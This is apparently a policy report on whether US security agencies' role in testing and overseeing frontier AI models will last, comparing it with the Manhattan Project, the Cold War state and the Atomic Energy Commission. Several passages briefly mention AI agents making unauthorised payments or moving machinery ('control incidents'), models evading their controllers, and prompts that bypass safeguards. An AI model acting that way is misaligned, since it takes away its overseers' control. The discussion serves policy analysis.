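On this view, full nationalization is a last resort. Several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. If officials can get the access and security they want through contracts and rules, owning the company adds cost and legal trouble for little extra control. Even in the researchers' most drastic scenario, set in 2035, the government buys only one company, a biotechnology start-up whose AI has made it easy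 to design lethal viruses. It then bans or licenses similar research elsewhere.

These obstacles would matter less to a government that was frightened enough. If officials believed that one company was about to build a system that could decide a war, they might well find the money and the legal authority. The prediction of soft control is therefore most likely to hold when officials are only moderately alarmed.

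The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and describes how it could deepen. The government first seeks visibility through model evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then sets conditions on risky releases and on who may use the models. Later it adds classified development work, secure facilities and government priority over computing capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint officials or a crisis occurs.

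According to The Cairo Review, the role could become permanent sooner if a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learn of a major advance too late, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or China makes a breakthrough. The Review expects a lasting system in which the companies stay private "but increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure". Defence contractors already work under a similar arrangement. They have private shareholders, but also security clearances, classified work and a duty to put government orders first in a crisis.

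Soft nationalization explains why officials would adopt more tools as their worries grow, but not why they would keep using them after the worries faded. The claim that the role will become permanent therefore also depends on the ratchet effect or on a danger that persists.

### From voluntary to expected

Although the executive order's testing programme is voluntary, several lawyers told their clients in 2026 to prepare for something more binding. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) headed one warning "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". It argues that once most of an industry follows a voluntary practice, that practice becomes the standard of care expected of a responsible company. If a developer skipped the review and criminals then used its model to shut down a hospital, the developer's lawyers would have to explain why it had not done what its competitors did.

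Staying out could also have commercial costs. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, written for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) think that a company might find it harder to win government contracts, get early help from federal cybersecurity programmes or become one of the "trusted partners". None of these is a legal penalty, but losing a large contract could hurt a company that sells to the government more than a fine would.

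Levi and colleagues also point out that the order continues a practice from 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test their systems before release. The practice has therefore survived one change of president, with a new emphasis on cyber attack and national security. Both law firm alerts appeared before officials had finished the framework, and law firms have a professional reason to raise risks early. But The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives already believed the government expected early access and regular consultation about big launches.

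### A threat with no end date

The Manhattan Project had a goal that it could reach. People who expect a permanent role in AI argue that the agencies have no such finishing line. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- Nobody can reliably withdraw a capability once it exists, because thieves can copy a model's weights and researchers elsewhere can learn the methods.
- Rival states have strong models of their own or expect to have them, and no government can be sure what another is training in secret.
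- Each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders can't finish the job by repairing today's software.
- A government that stops testing and watching therefore falls behind, even if nothing has gone wrong for years.

The agencies' involvement may also help to prolong the danger. The Cairo Review argues that the more seriously Americans take the risk of catastrophic attacks, the stronger their case for denying China the technology. China then has more reason to regard American AI companies as part of a national-security project. Both governments feel pressure to draw their own companies closer, and officials on each side can cite the other's behaviour as proof that they were right.

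Terrorism is an earlier example of a threat without a clear end, since no enemy government could surrender and end the "War on Terror". A commentary from the F. A. Hayek Program at George Mason University applies the ratchet to that war and finds that the war created conditions for government to expand in every respect.

The weak point in this argument is the inference from a permanent danger to a permanent role for these particular agencies. Influenza is a permanent danger too, and civilian health authorities do most of the work against it. Even if the agencies stay involved, they may not have to work with frontier companies. If freely downloadable models become good enough at hacking, the NSA could study those without asking any developer for access. The argument shows that somebody will need to keep watching advanced AI, but not that military and intelligence agencies must do it from inside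 the companies' release process.

### Who wants permanence and who fears it

Those who welcome a lasting role usually begin with the risk of theft. A company can hire good security staff, but it can't collect intelligence on the foreign intelligence service trying to rob it. Continuity also improves testing, since evaluators who have examined five generations of models are more likely to notice something odd in the sixth. Specialists may be reluctant to leave well-paid jobs for an office that could close within a year. Vinh Nguyen proposes legislation meant to secure these benefits while limiting the agencies. The companies also have their own reasons to stay close to the state. The Cairo Review points to their need for government support in getting chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets.

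The other side worries most about secrecy. Federal agencies normally publish a draft standard and invite comments before adopting it, but Ropes & Gray note that the classified test criteria will not go through that process. Higgs warns that governments in a crisis have historically tended to widen surveillance far beyond real spies and saboteurs, which silences peaceful critics. Government power over releases could also be self-defeating. The Cairo Review expects some foreign customers to turn to open models, particularly Chinese ones, if they think Washington may cut off an American model without warning.

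### How well the argument holds up

The events of 2026 fit the early part of the ratchet. A crisis came, officials took on new work, and some of that work drew on plans they already had. But a temporary project would go through the same expansion phase. The two would differ in the retrenchment phase, which has not yet begun.

US AI policy has already been scaled back slightly once. The Cairo Review recalls that Biden's 2023 order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government. That requirement lost its basis when Trump rescinded the order, and the testing programme he set up in 2026 is voluntary. The government remained interested in seeing the models after the change of president but lost its power to insist. This is better evidence that it will have a lasting role as evaluator than that its legal authority will only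 grow.

Scholars and commentators have also questioned whether crises caused so much of the growth in government. In a 2014 discussion on Econlib, an economics website, participants considered the economist Tyler Cowen's example of Sweden, which acquired a large state without fighting in either world war. One participant replied that Sweden still went through the crises of those years. If so, the example supports the view that danger alone is enough to expand government. Another participant observed that some important steps came just before the First World War, including the constitutional amendment that allowed a federal income tax in the United States.

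Some of this is consistent with the ratchet, which allows for steady growth in normal times as long as crises add to it. But the problem is serious for AI, because banks, universities and law firms have all adopted it without a national emergency, and the Defense Department would surely have done so too. Heavy use of GenAI.mil is therefore poor evidence of a ratchet. The NSA's power to label a commercial model is better evidence, since ordinary technological progress would not have produced it.

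Critics also object, more fundamentally, that the theory rests on a particular ideological view of what counts as government control. Law shapes every market, for instance through contracts and patents, so there is no neutral baseline for measuring intrusion. If Congress replaced informal requests to delay a model with a published 30-day review and a right of appeal, the state would have more formal power, but companies might be freer in practice. Whether that counts as another turn of the ratchet depends on whether the observer measures the state's formal power or companies' freedom in practice.

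Government activity sometimes shrinks after it has grown, which is another problem for treating the ratchet as a law of nature. The economists Coyne and Hall use the ratchet to explain the growth of the American nuclear arsenal through the Second World War and the Cold War, but they also have to explain the later reduction in warheads, and they emphasise ideology as a constraint on government. Higgs himself says the ratchet depends on the public looking to government first in an emergency. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* notes that opponents of foreign wars have been predicting a garrison state for generations. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, Friedberg (2000) credits American distrust of central power with restraining the Cold War state.

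A fair test of the ratchet needs a baseline chosen in advance, because otherwise a believer can treat growth as confirmation and decline as the retrenchment phase. January 2025 is a reasonable baseline, since the NSA and the AI Safety Institute already had the testing and security roles they had acquired under Biden. The ratchet would have failed in this case if alarm over AI subsided for a few years, a new president took office and the agencies did no more than the trend from that baseline would suggest.

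The lawyers' prediction could fail sooner. A developer might release a model that matches covered ones at hacking, give the government no early access, and still keep its contracts and its place among the trusted partners. If several companies did this without consequences, it would show that review had stayed voluntary. The argument that the role will last because the threat is endless would be weaker if the agencies gave up their roles while rival states still had dangerous models.

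Researchers could also test whether fear keeps the agencies involved, as the garrison-state argument claims. *The Garrison State in America* (Fitch 1985) used content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, to study trends in expectations of violence. The same method could be applied to official speeches and budget requests about AI. If the agencies kept their powers after talk of attack faded, budgets and clients would be a better explanation than fear.

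## The case that the role will stay temporary

Two groups that agree on little else predict that the role will be temporary. One expects the agencies to keep relying on contracts and presidential orders that create nothing lasting. The other expects, or wants, a single huge government project to build the most advanced AI, which would close once it reached its goal.

### Why the garrison state never arrived

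The Cold War gave the United States the kind of lasting danger Lasswell had in mind. Friedberg asks why the country met it without building a much more powerful state. He studies five ways a government turns people and wealth into military strength: taxation, conscription, arms production, military research, and support for the industries defence relies on. For each, he examines the options that had serious backing between 1945 and about 1961. In every case, the main alternatives to Washington's choice would have demanded more of society and given central government more power. These alternatives included economic controls, central planning, public weapons factories and a centralised state role in developing technology, according to a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books.

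Friedberg puts most weight on institutions and ideas. The division of power between president and Congress gave opponents of a stronger state many chances to block it, and widespread distrust of government helped them win arguments. Many senior officials shared that distrust. National leaders elsewhere have often been the keenest state-builders, but some of the highest US officials were the most resolute opponents. Dwight Eisenhower, a former supreme Allied commander, used his farewell address as president in January 1961 to warn against the influence of the "military-industrial complex".

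The political scientist Stephen Krasner offered a simpler explanation, that nuclear weapons let a weak government field a formidable force. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and responded very differently. Some Americans also proposed responses to the bomb that would have required a far stronger state. If Friedberg is right, a dangerous technology doesn't by itself determine how much control a government takes, and the same could be true of AI.

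Distrust of government control is still common in Washington. On 19 September 2026, Trump promised that the government would do nothing to hold back AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump has announced plans for new 'AI Force' and 'AI Czar'*. Ten days later, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the same administration had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer. Its officials generally dislike regulation but still intervene when a particular model worries them.

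Business opposition is also less reliable than it used to be. Friedberg counts self-interest among the reasons people resisted a bigger state after 1945. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a federal framework for the most powerful AI developers, though neither asked for nationalization, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence and security software company Palantir, said the two companies had turned to the state because they wanted to shift their legal liabilities and shore up their finances. Karp has his own interest in how Washington spends its money, and he offered no proof of their motives. Still, if large companies invite the government in, business resistance will do less to limit its role.

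The main problem with citing Friedberg here is that he explains why the Cold War state stayed limited but doesn't claim it was temporary. He accepts that it grew, and finds that after about fifteen years of experiment, the broad outlines of American strategy stayed largely fixed until the Cold War ended. The historian Michael Hogan judges the same years more harshly in *A Cross of Iron*, stressing higher taxes, military influence in civilian affairs and an increasingly "imperial" presidency. The two disagree about how moderate the result was, but neither describes the build-up as temporary.

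### Orders that the next president can cancel

Presidential orders give the contracts-only view better support, because a later president, acting alone, can cancel them. Biden's order of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months. It required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any existing model had used. They also had to explain how they would reduce the dangers and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

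Biden's national security memorandum on AI lasted nineteen months before Trump replaced it. If Executive Order 14409 survives until the next inauguration, in January 2029, it will have been in force for about 31 months, longer than Biden's memorandum. The Super Intelligence Force looks even less likely to last. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This gives it influence while they are in office, but no government department would lose much if the next president let it lapse.

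Trump's reversals ended the companies' duty to report, but the government remained interested in testing their models. Because the rules can be revoked, there is good reason to expect them to keep changing, but this is weaker evidence that the agencies will end their involvement.

Friedberg's point about divided government also applies to repealing laws. The many chances to block legislation make it hard to give an agency a new statutory power and just as hard to take one away. Congress has already put the NSA's AI Security Center into law.

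### The obstacles to a state takeover

The contracts-only view also draws on the practical difficulty of taking over the companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers nationalization or a fully state-run project "very unlikely". His reasons are cost, law, and a government that has lost both the habit and the capacity:

- Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition.
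- A state-run project could shut companies out of frontier AI, so they would fight it.
- Washington has shown little interest in large nationalizations or state-run projects for decades, and has little recent experience of either.
- Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A government that stopped them profiting from AI could bring down the stock market.

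The legal obstacle is the least certain. Belfield describes the obvious statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, as built around making companies fill government orders first, which gives the government much less power than running them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading also lets the president control how scarce materials and services are distributed. If a government project claimed enough chips under that power, the state would have a monopoly on training frontier models without owning any companies. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

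Belfield does not expect the government to stay at arm's length, so his argument is sometimes a poor fit for people who do. He proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies form a partnership to share the cost of training frontier models. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has a private lead contractor, allied governments that pay for different levels of access, and notorious delays. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow with each generation of chips and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. American security agencies would guard its data centres and vet its staff, a role that could last even without state ownership.

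Belfield also doubts that companies can protect themselves against the best foreign intelligence services. Real protection might require windowless rooms, no personal phones, and questions about an engineer's finances, drug habits and relatives abroad. If only one company adopted such rules, it would lose researchers to its competitors, so he expects companies to accept them only if the government requires them of every company and helps.

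Others doubt that the arm's-length arrangement can last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call it "Light-Touch" and say they have seen no credible account of how it stays stable. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to military and economic power, though they grant that ordinary commercial development alarms China less than a military project would. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI far beyond human ability could come soon and cause human extinction. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to think the arrangement will break down.

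### Private money against public money

The companies' spending is the clearest evidence that the state remains a minor partner. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on buildings, equipment and computers, according to the Financial Times' count after first-quarter results. The table compares this with the defence sums described earlier.

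| Public money | Amount | Share of the four companies' 2026 plans | Time they would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four company agreements of July 2025, combined ceiling | $0.8 billion | 0.1% | About 10 hours |
| "AI Arsenal" request for 2027 | $29.5 billion | 4% | 15 days |
| Request for government-owned AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 6% | 23 days |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group request for 2027 | Nearly $55 billion | 8% | 28 days |

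Several of these figures overstate military or private spending on frontier AI. A contract ceiling is the most the Defense Department may spend over the life of an agreement, so annual spending could be far lower than $800 million. The other three rows are requests, which Congress can cut. Some of them may overlap, so their sum could count the same money twice. The Autonomous Warfare Group's request is largely for drones. The $725 billion in private spending also pays for ordinary cloud services and other business that has little to do with frontier models.

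Even on a generous estimate, the department's spending with the companies is small compared with their own investment. It would struggle to steer a company's research by threatening to withhold a contract worth a few hours of the industry's spending. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), Adam Tooze traces this to a broad shift in research funding from the public to the private sector after the Cold War. The technology companies at first funded their AI work with their own cash.

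But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The Defense Department's entire budget is about a trillion dollars a year, more than the four companies' combined plans, so the United States could pay for a frontier project if its leaders were willing to give up other things. Spending is also a poor measure of control. The NSA's director needs a few testers and some computing time to label a model as covered, however many billions the developer has invested.

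The gap could also narrow if private money runs short. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that the run used up. He thought this could reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, with the data centre behind it costing about ten times as much. He suggested that a trillion-dollar data centre would probably be too expensive for any company and would need a state's backing. Tooze adds that the companies have moved from spending their own cash to relying on Wall Street. If investors pulled back, some developers might welcome government money on terms they would refuse today.

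The contracts-only view would be wrong if Congress passed a law establishing frontier testing and funded it every year, and the president who takes office in 2029 kept it running. The view would also be doubtful if that president cancelled Executive Order 14409 but signed a replacement giving the NSA much the same work. It would gain support if the order lapsed, the early-access programme stopped, and no other body started testing unreleased models in its place.

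### Proposals for one crash programme

The best-known statements of the crash-programme view date from 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, "The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because no start-up could be trusted with anything so powerful. He thought the companies might become something like defence contractors, or join the government in a single venture, with the leading researchers moving to a secure site. He did not expect officials to seize the companies.

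That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Tooze recalls that the White House also linked its Genesis Mission, an AI initiative, to the original Manhattan Project.

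By December 2026, private companies were still training all the leading American models. The commission's idea would start from a very different position than the atomic bomb project did. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government began the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. An AI project would have to gather people, chips and methods that companies already have, and persuade researchers to give up much of their freedom and possibly some of their pay.

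In late 2026 there were also calls for outright nationalization, which people sometimes confuse with a crash programme. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Someone who holds this view has no obvious reason to return the companies to private owners. A crash programme is temporary only if its supporters want a particular result more than they want lasting public control.

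### Objections to racing

Critics of a national race mostly accept its supporters' view of how powerful AI could become. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. If the first country with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have strong reason to stop it before it finished, by force if necessary. A rushed project would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, and success would threaten democracy at home by putting enormous power in a few people's hands.

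Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together and each races only because it fears that the other will, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Reliable ways to check on a rival would therefore do more good than a faster project. Governments may not see the choice this way, which weakens the argument. A leader who thinks superintelligence can be controlled and would end the rivalry on favorable terms might prefer winning to mutual restraint.

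*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, predicts that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, for instance with cyber attacks on its data centres. The expectation of sabotage could deter everyone from racing, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher find it hard to judge how stable this would be. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. If a country could train a powerful model in secret or in a few small sites, the deterrent would fail.

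Neither alternative would necessarily reduce the agencies' role. Someone would have to verify mutual restraint, and a balance based on sabotage would require intelligence services to keep watching foreign projects and stay ready to disable them for as long as it lasted.

### What a careful project would require

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven safety features that could reduce the risks if it did. The right-hand column of the table discusses whether each feature could end with the project.

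| Safety feature | What it would involve | Could it end with the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular risk reports, an emergency channel to the president and protection for staff who dissent | Yes |
| Pause protocols | Power for technical staff to halt training at once, with senior approval for longer pauses | Yes |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to approve or block major steps | Only if Congress set an end date or abolished the board |
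| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams to check safety work and estimate the danger | Yes; Congress has created special inspectors for single programmes |
| Geopolitics division | Tracking rivals' progress and planning for crises | Unlikely while rivals remain |
| Verification project | Technology to check compliance with an international agreement | No, if governments signed one |
| Automated research plan | Limits on using AI to speed up AI research | Yes, unless another body continued the research |

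The board would have the most power. Before the project trained a new model, used it internally or gave it wider access to other systems, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to write these powers into law, and suggests that the president nominate board members and the Senate approve them, much as they do for nuclear safety bodies.

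For emergencies, she cites CRITIC as a model, a system the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under an hour. The NSA later ran the network, and she suggests the agency could run a similar one for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities.

These precautions are hard to reconcile with a race. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a convincing safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible with present methods, so the project would probably have to pause. Pausing would be easier for a single project because no American competitor could overtake it, but foreign competitors still could. Officials who had justified the project by the need to beat China would be under great pressure to continue. A project with these precautions also looks less temporary, because a board with a statute, expert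 staff and recurring decisions meets several markers of a standing institution.

### Whether success could end it

Unlike an atomic bomb, AGI has no agreed test of success. If a crash project announced that it had built a system as capable as a human expert, officials could still ask whether it was reliable, whether China had something similar, and whether the next version would be much stronger. Each question would give them a reason to keep the researchers and data centres.

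Barnett and Scher ask how a national project would end. They suppose it seeks a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military power to override every rival. To keep that advantage, the United States would have to prevent other countries from building an equal system, perhaps through AI-enabled surveillance abroad. If the project decided that its own work was too dangerous and sought an international halt instead, governments would have to monitor computing for years, possibly decades. In either case, reaching the goal would create more work for the security agencies.

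Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. The Army gave up the Manhattan Project soon after the war, yet a Brookings study cited by Tooze estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion in 1990s dollars on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996.

Congress would find it much easier to stop paying for a disappointing project than to dismantle one that had given the country a lead. The Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and aimed to develop machine intelligence, wound down after about a decade without reaching its main goals. Barnett and Scher list several ways a new project could fall short, including too little computing power, disappointing returns from using AI to do AI research, and a limit to what current methods can achieve.

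Aschenbrenner's forecast will be wrong if 2028 ends with no government AGI project while private models keep improving. Whether such a project would be temporary can only be tested later. Its founders could show that they intend it to be temporary by writing an end date into the law, funding it for a fixed period and deciding in advance who would receive the models and computers. If another agency held most of the same staff, machines and duties five years after the project met its goal, the programme would have continued despite its formal closure.

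## The argument over civilian or security leadership

People who accept that the government will keep testing frontier models still disagree about which part of it should lead. The lead office chooses the tests, judges the results and decides who hears about them. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited Washington Post reporting that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should lead. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that White House cyber officials were also discussing a plan for the Defense Department to lead safety testing of AI used at every level of government. Trump eventually gave the director of the NSA the most important decision, which was to determine which models count as covered.

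Few people on either side want to exclude the other. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he also wanted the Commerce Department to take part.

### Knowledge that only security agencies hold

Nuclear weapons provide the clearest argument for security leadership. A tester who asks a model how to build a bomb has to know whether the answer would work. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, so someone without a clearance can't evaluate the answer.

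Anthropic therefore began working in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The agency tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. It then gave the company a list, in a form Anthropic's staff could see, of warning signs that separate weapons work from ordinary questions about reactors or medicine. Together they built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests. Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when nearly all conversations are harmless. Still, the project turned secret knowledge into a tool a private company could use.

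The Energy Department is a civilian department, and its experts advised Anthropic on the project but didn't decide whether the company could release a model. The project therefore doesn't show that an intelligence agency should be in charge.

Cyber testing has a similar problem. Anyone can measure a model's hacking skill on public exercises, but only people with classified knowledge can tell whether it has found a technique that a foreign service already uses, or could get into a well-defended military network. Intelligence agencies may also learn of a planned theft from an AI company before the company does. Even Senator Budd's office, in its letter defending CAISI, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and listed theft and the poisoning of training data among the threats it could help counter.

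In his assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen makes a broader case, which he calls "assured intelligence". Biden's approach sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body. Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, brings testing in-house and makes proof of reliability a condition of the contract. A system must work as required, cope with unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable if it drifts. The agencies need their own evaluators, benchmarks, computing power and test range to check this. Responsibility stays with the commanders and agency heads who use the system.

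This is a good argument for any customer whose mistakes can kill people. A commander can't learn from a general civilian test how a model performs on a jammed network or with intercepted messages in a rare dialect. The argument is less persuasive as a reason for the NSA to label models that banks and hospitals will use. Nguyen himself wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation. Horowitz agrees that humans in the chain of command should be accountable, but says this works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks. He doubts that many people trust the present White House to do so.

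### The interest in keeping flaws secret

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw in a common operating system, its defenders want the manufacturer to repair it, while its intelligence collectors may want to leave it unrepaired. According to DiMolfetta, the agency has reportedly used Mythos for both purposes. A model that finds hundreds of flaws would make the conflict between defenders and collectors much more frequent.

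If the NSA received a new model 30 days before a group of banks and power companies did, its staff could spend those days looking for ways into foreign systems that run the same software as the banks. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a software repair to keep such access open while testing a frontier model, but the worry is that outsiders would have no way to tell if it had.

One possible reason for distrust is an earlier episode at the standards laboratory that now houses CAISI. In 2006, the laboratory approved an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. Researchers warned the next year that the method's designer could have built in a secret way to read the encrypted messages. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, added to the suspicion, and the laboratory dropped the method. Its civilian status had offered little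 protection because the laboratory relied on the NSA's expertise.

The government already has a procedure for deciding what to do with flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" here is an agency's stake in the decision. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, the process has five main steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
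2. A secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
4. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board votes. It includes the Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security departments as well as the CIA and the Defense Department, and an agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.
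5. After a decision to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven business days if possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision each year.

The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and how useful the flaw is for spying or military operations. This is a real check because the agency that wants to exploit a flaw doesn't decide alone, but it has gaps. The charter exempts some flaws that the government learns about under confidentiality agreements with partners, and a president can rewrite it. The first public figures, for 2023, included 39 disclosures but not the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders can't calculate the proportion disclosed.

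Keeping a software flaw secret can go badly wrong. The NSA reportedly used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before someone stole and published the tool. Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

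Frontier models strain the process in a different way. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change to handle the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws. A rough calculation supports this. If models turned up 1,000 flaws a month that needed a decision, and the board spent ten minutes on each, it would have to meet for about 167 hours, roughly a full working month. The board would need to sort flaws by fixed rules, and a rule favouring disclosure would have very different effects from one favouring keeping them secret.

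The charter is also a poor fit for flaws in the models themselves. It was written for ordinary software and hardware, and it is unclear whether it covers a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. An intelligence service could have good reason to keep such a prompt secret if its rivals used the same model.

The executive order's clearinghouse offers a more open route for flaws that companies find. The clearinghouse, which the administration named Gold Eagle, removes duplicate reports and discloses flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage the clearinghouse together. A flaw that the NSA found with its own copy of a model could still go through the older process first.

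### What a secret benchmark leaves out

The second objection to security leadership is that the NSA's benchmark is secret. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts that the NSA has a reason for the secrecy. But in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) contrasts the benchmark with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually review. Trump's order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Many of the security staff who protect American infrastructure won't know how the NSA measures the danger they face.

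The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the judgement on each model, with no outside validation. An error in either could easily go unnoticed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. A company could have a launch date and customers waiting without knowing when it would get an answer.

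Some secrecy is compatible with outside checking. In July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, CAISI's parent laboratory started a test programme that uses sequestered data, which developers don't get to see. School examiners similarly keep the questions secret until the day of the exam but publish the syllabus and the results. The NSA could probably not publish every result, since a high score would reveal a useful weapon, but it could let cleared outside experts repeat the tests.

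The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model could score badly on it and still help someone make a pathogen, or evade the people supposed to control it. Hickok also complains that the order leaves out privacy and civil liberties, even though it could give the NSA early access to systems trained on vast amounts of personal data.

The NSA has done some public work on loss of control since Hickok wrote in June. In October it published incident practices with CAISI and CISA that cover more than hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the computer system is the target in a normal cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI agent is the source of a "control incident". An agent that made an unauthorised payment or moved machinery without permission could qualify, but not if a hacker had tricked it into doing so, because it would then be following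 somebody's instructions. The practices cover how companies should prepare and respond, but they don't set a test that a model must take before release, so Hickok's criticism of the benchmark still holds.

The privacy group EPIC criticizes NSPM-11 on civil liberties grounds. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions. NSPM-11 includes a promise to respect the law but no equivalent framework. It also refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. These complaints are about how agencies use AI, not how they test commercial models, but they suggest that an office working under NSPM-11 would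 have little guidance on how to look for threats to civil liberties in a company's model.

Civilian testing has not always been open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the standards laboratory's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not guarantee public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier developer. Under either kind of leadership, a voluntary system still lets companies release powerful models without a meaningful evaluation, a problem Representative Don Beyer raised in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

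### What happened to the Atomic Energy Commission

Putting civilians in charge doesn't remove conflicts of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over nuclear work from the Army. From 1954, the law required it both to help private companies build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from the stations' hazards. Any serious safety problem it found could slow the industry it was supposed to promote.

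The commission handled bad news poorly. In 1964 and 1965, its experts updated an earlier study of a severe reactor accident and estimated that the worst case could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the estimate, and the papers became public only in 1973.

A dispute about emergency cooling did more damage. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor can lose the water that cools its core, so an emergency system has to pump in more. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the mock core. The commission argued, reasonably, that the test rig didn't represent a full-sized reactor, but it tried to settle the matter out of public view. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules.

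Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own research office and a duty to report serious events to Congress. It gave reactor development and nuclear weapons to another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department. Regulators who delayed a power station were therefore no longer setting back their own agency's programme.

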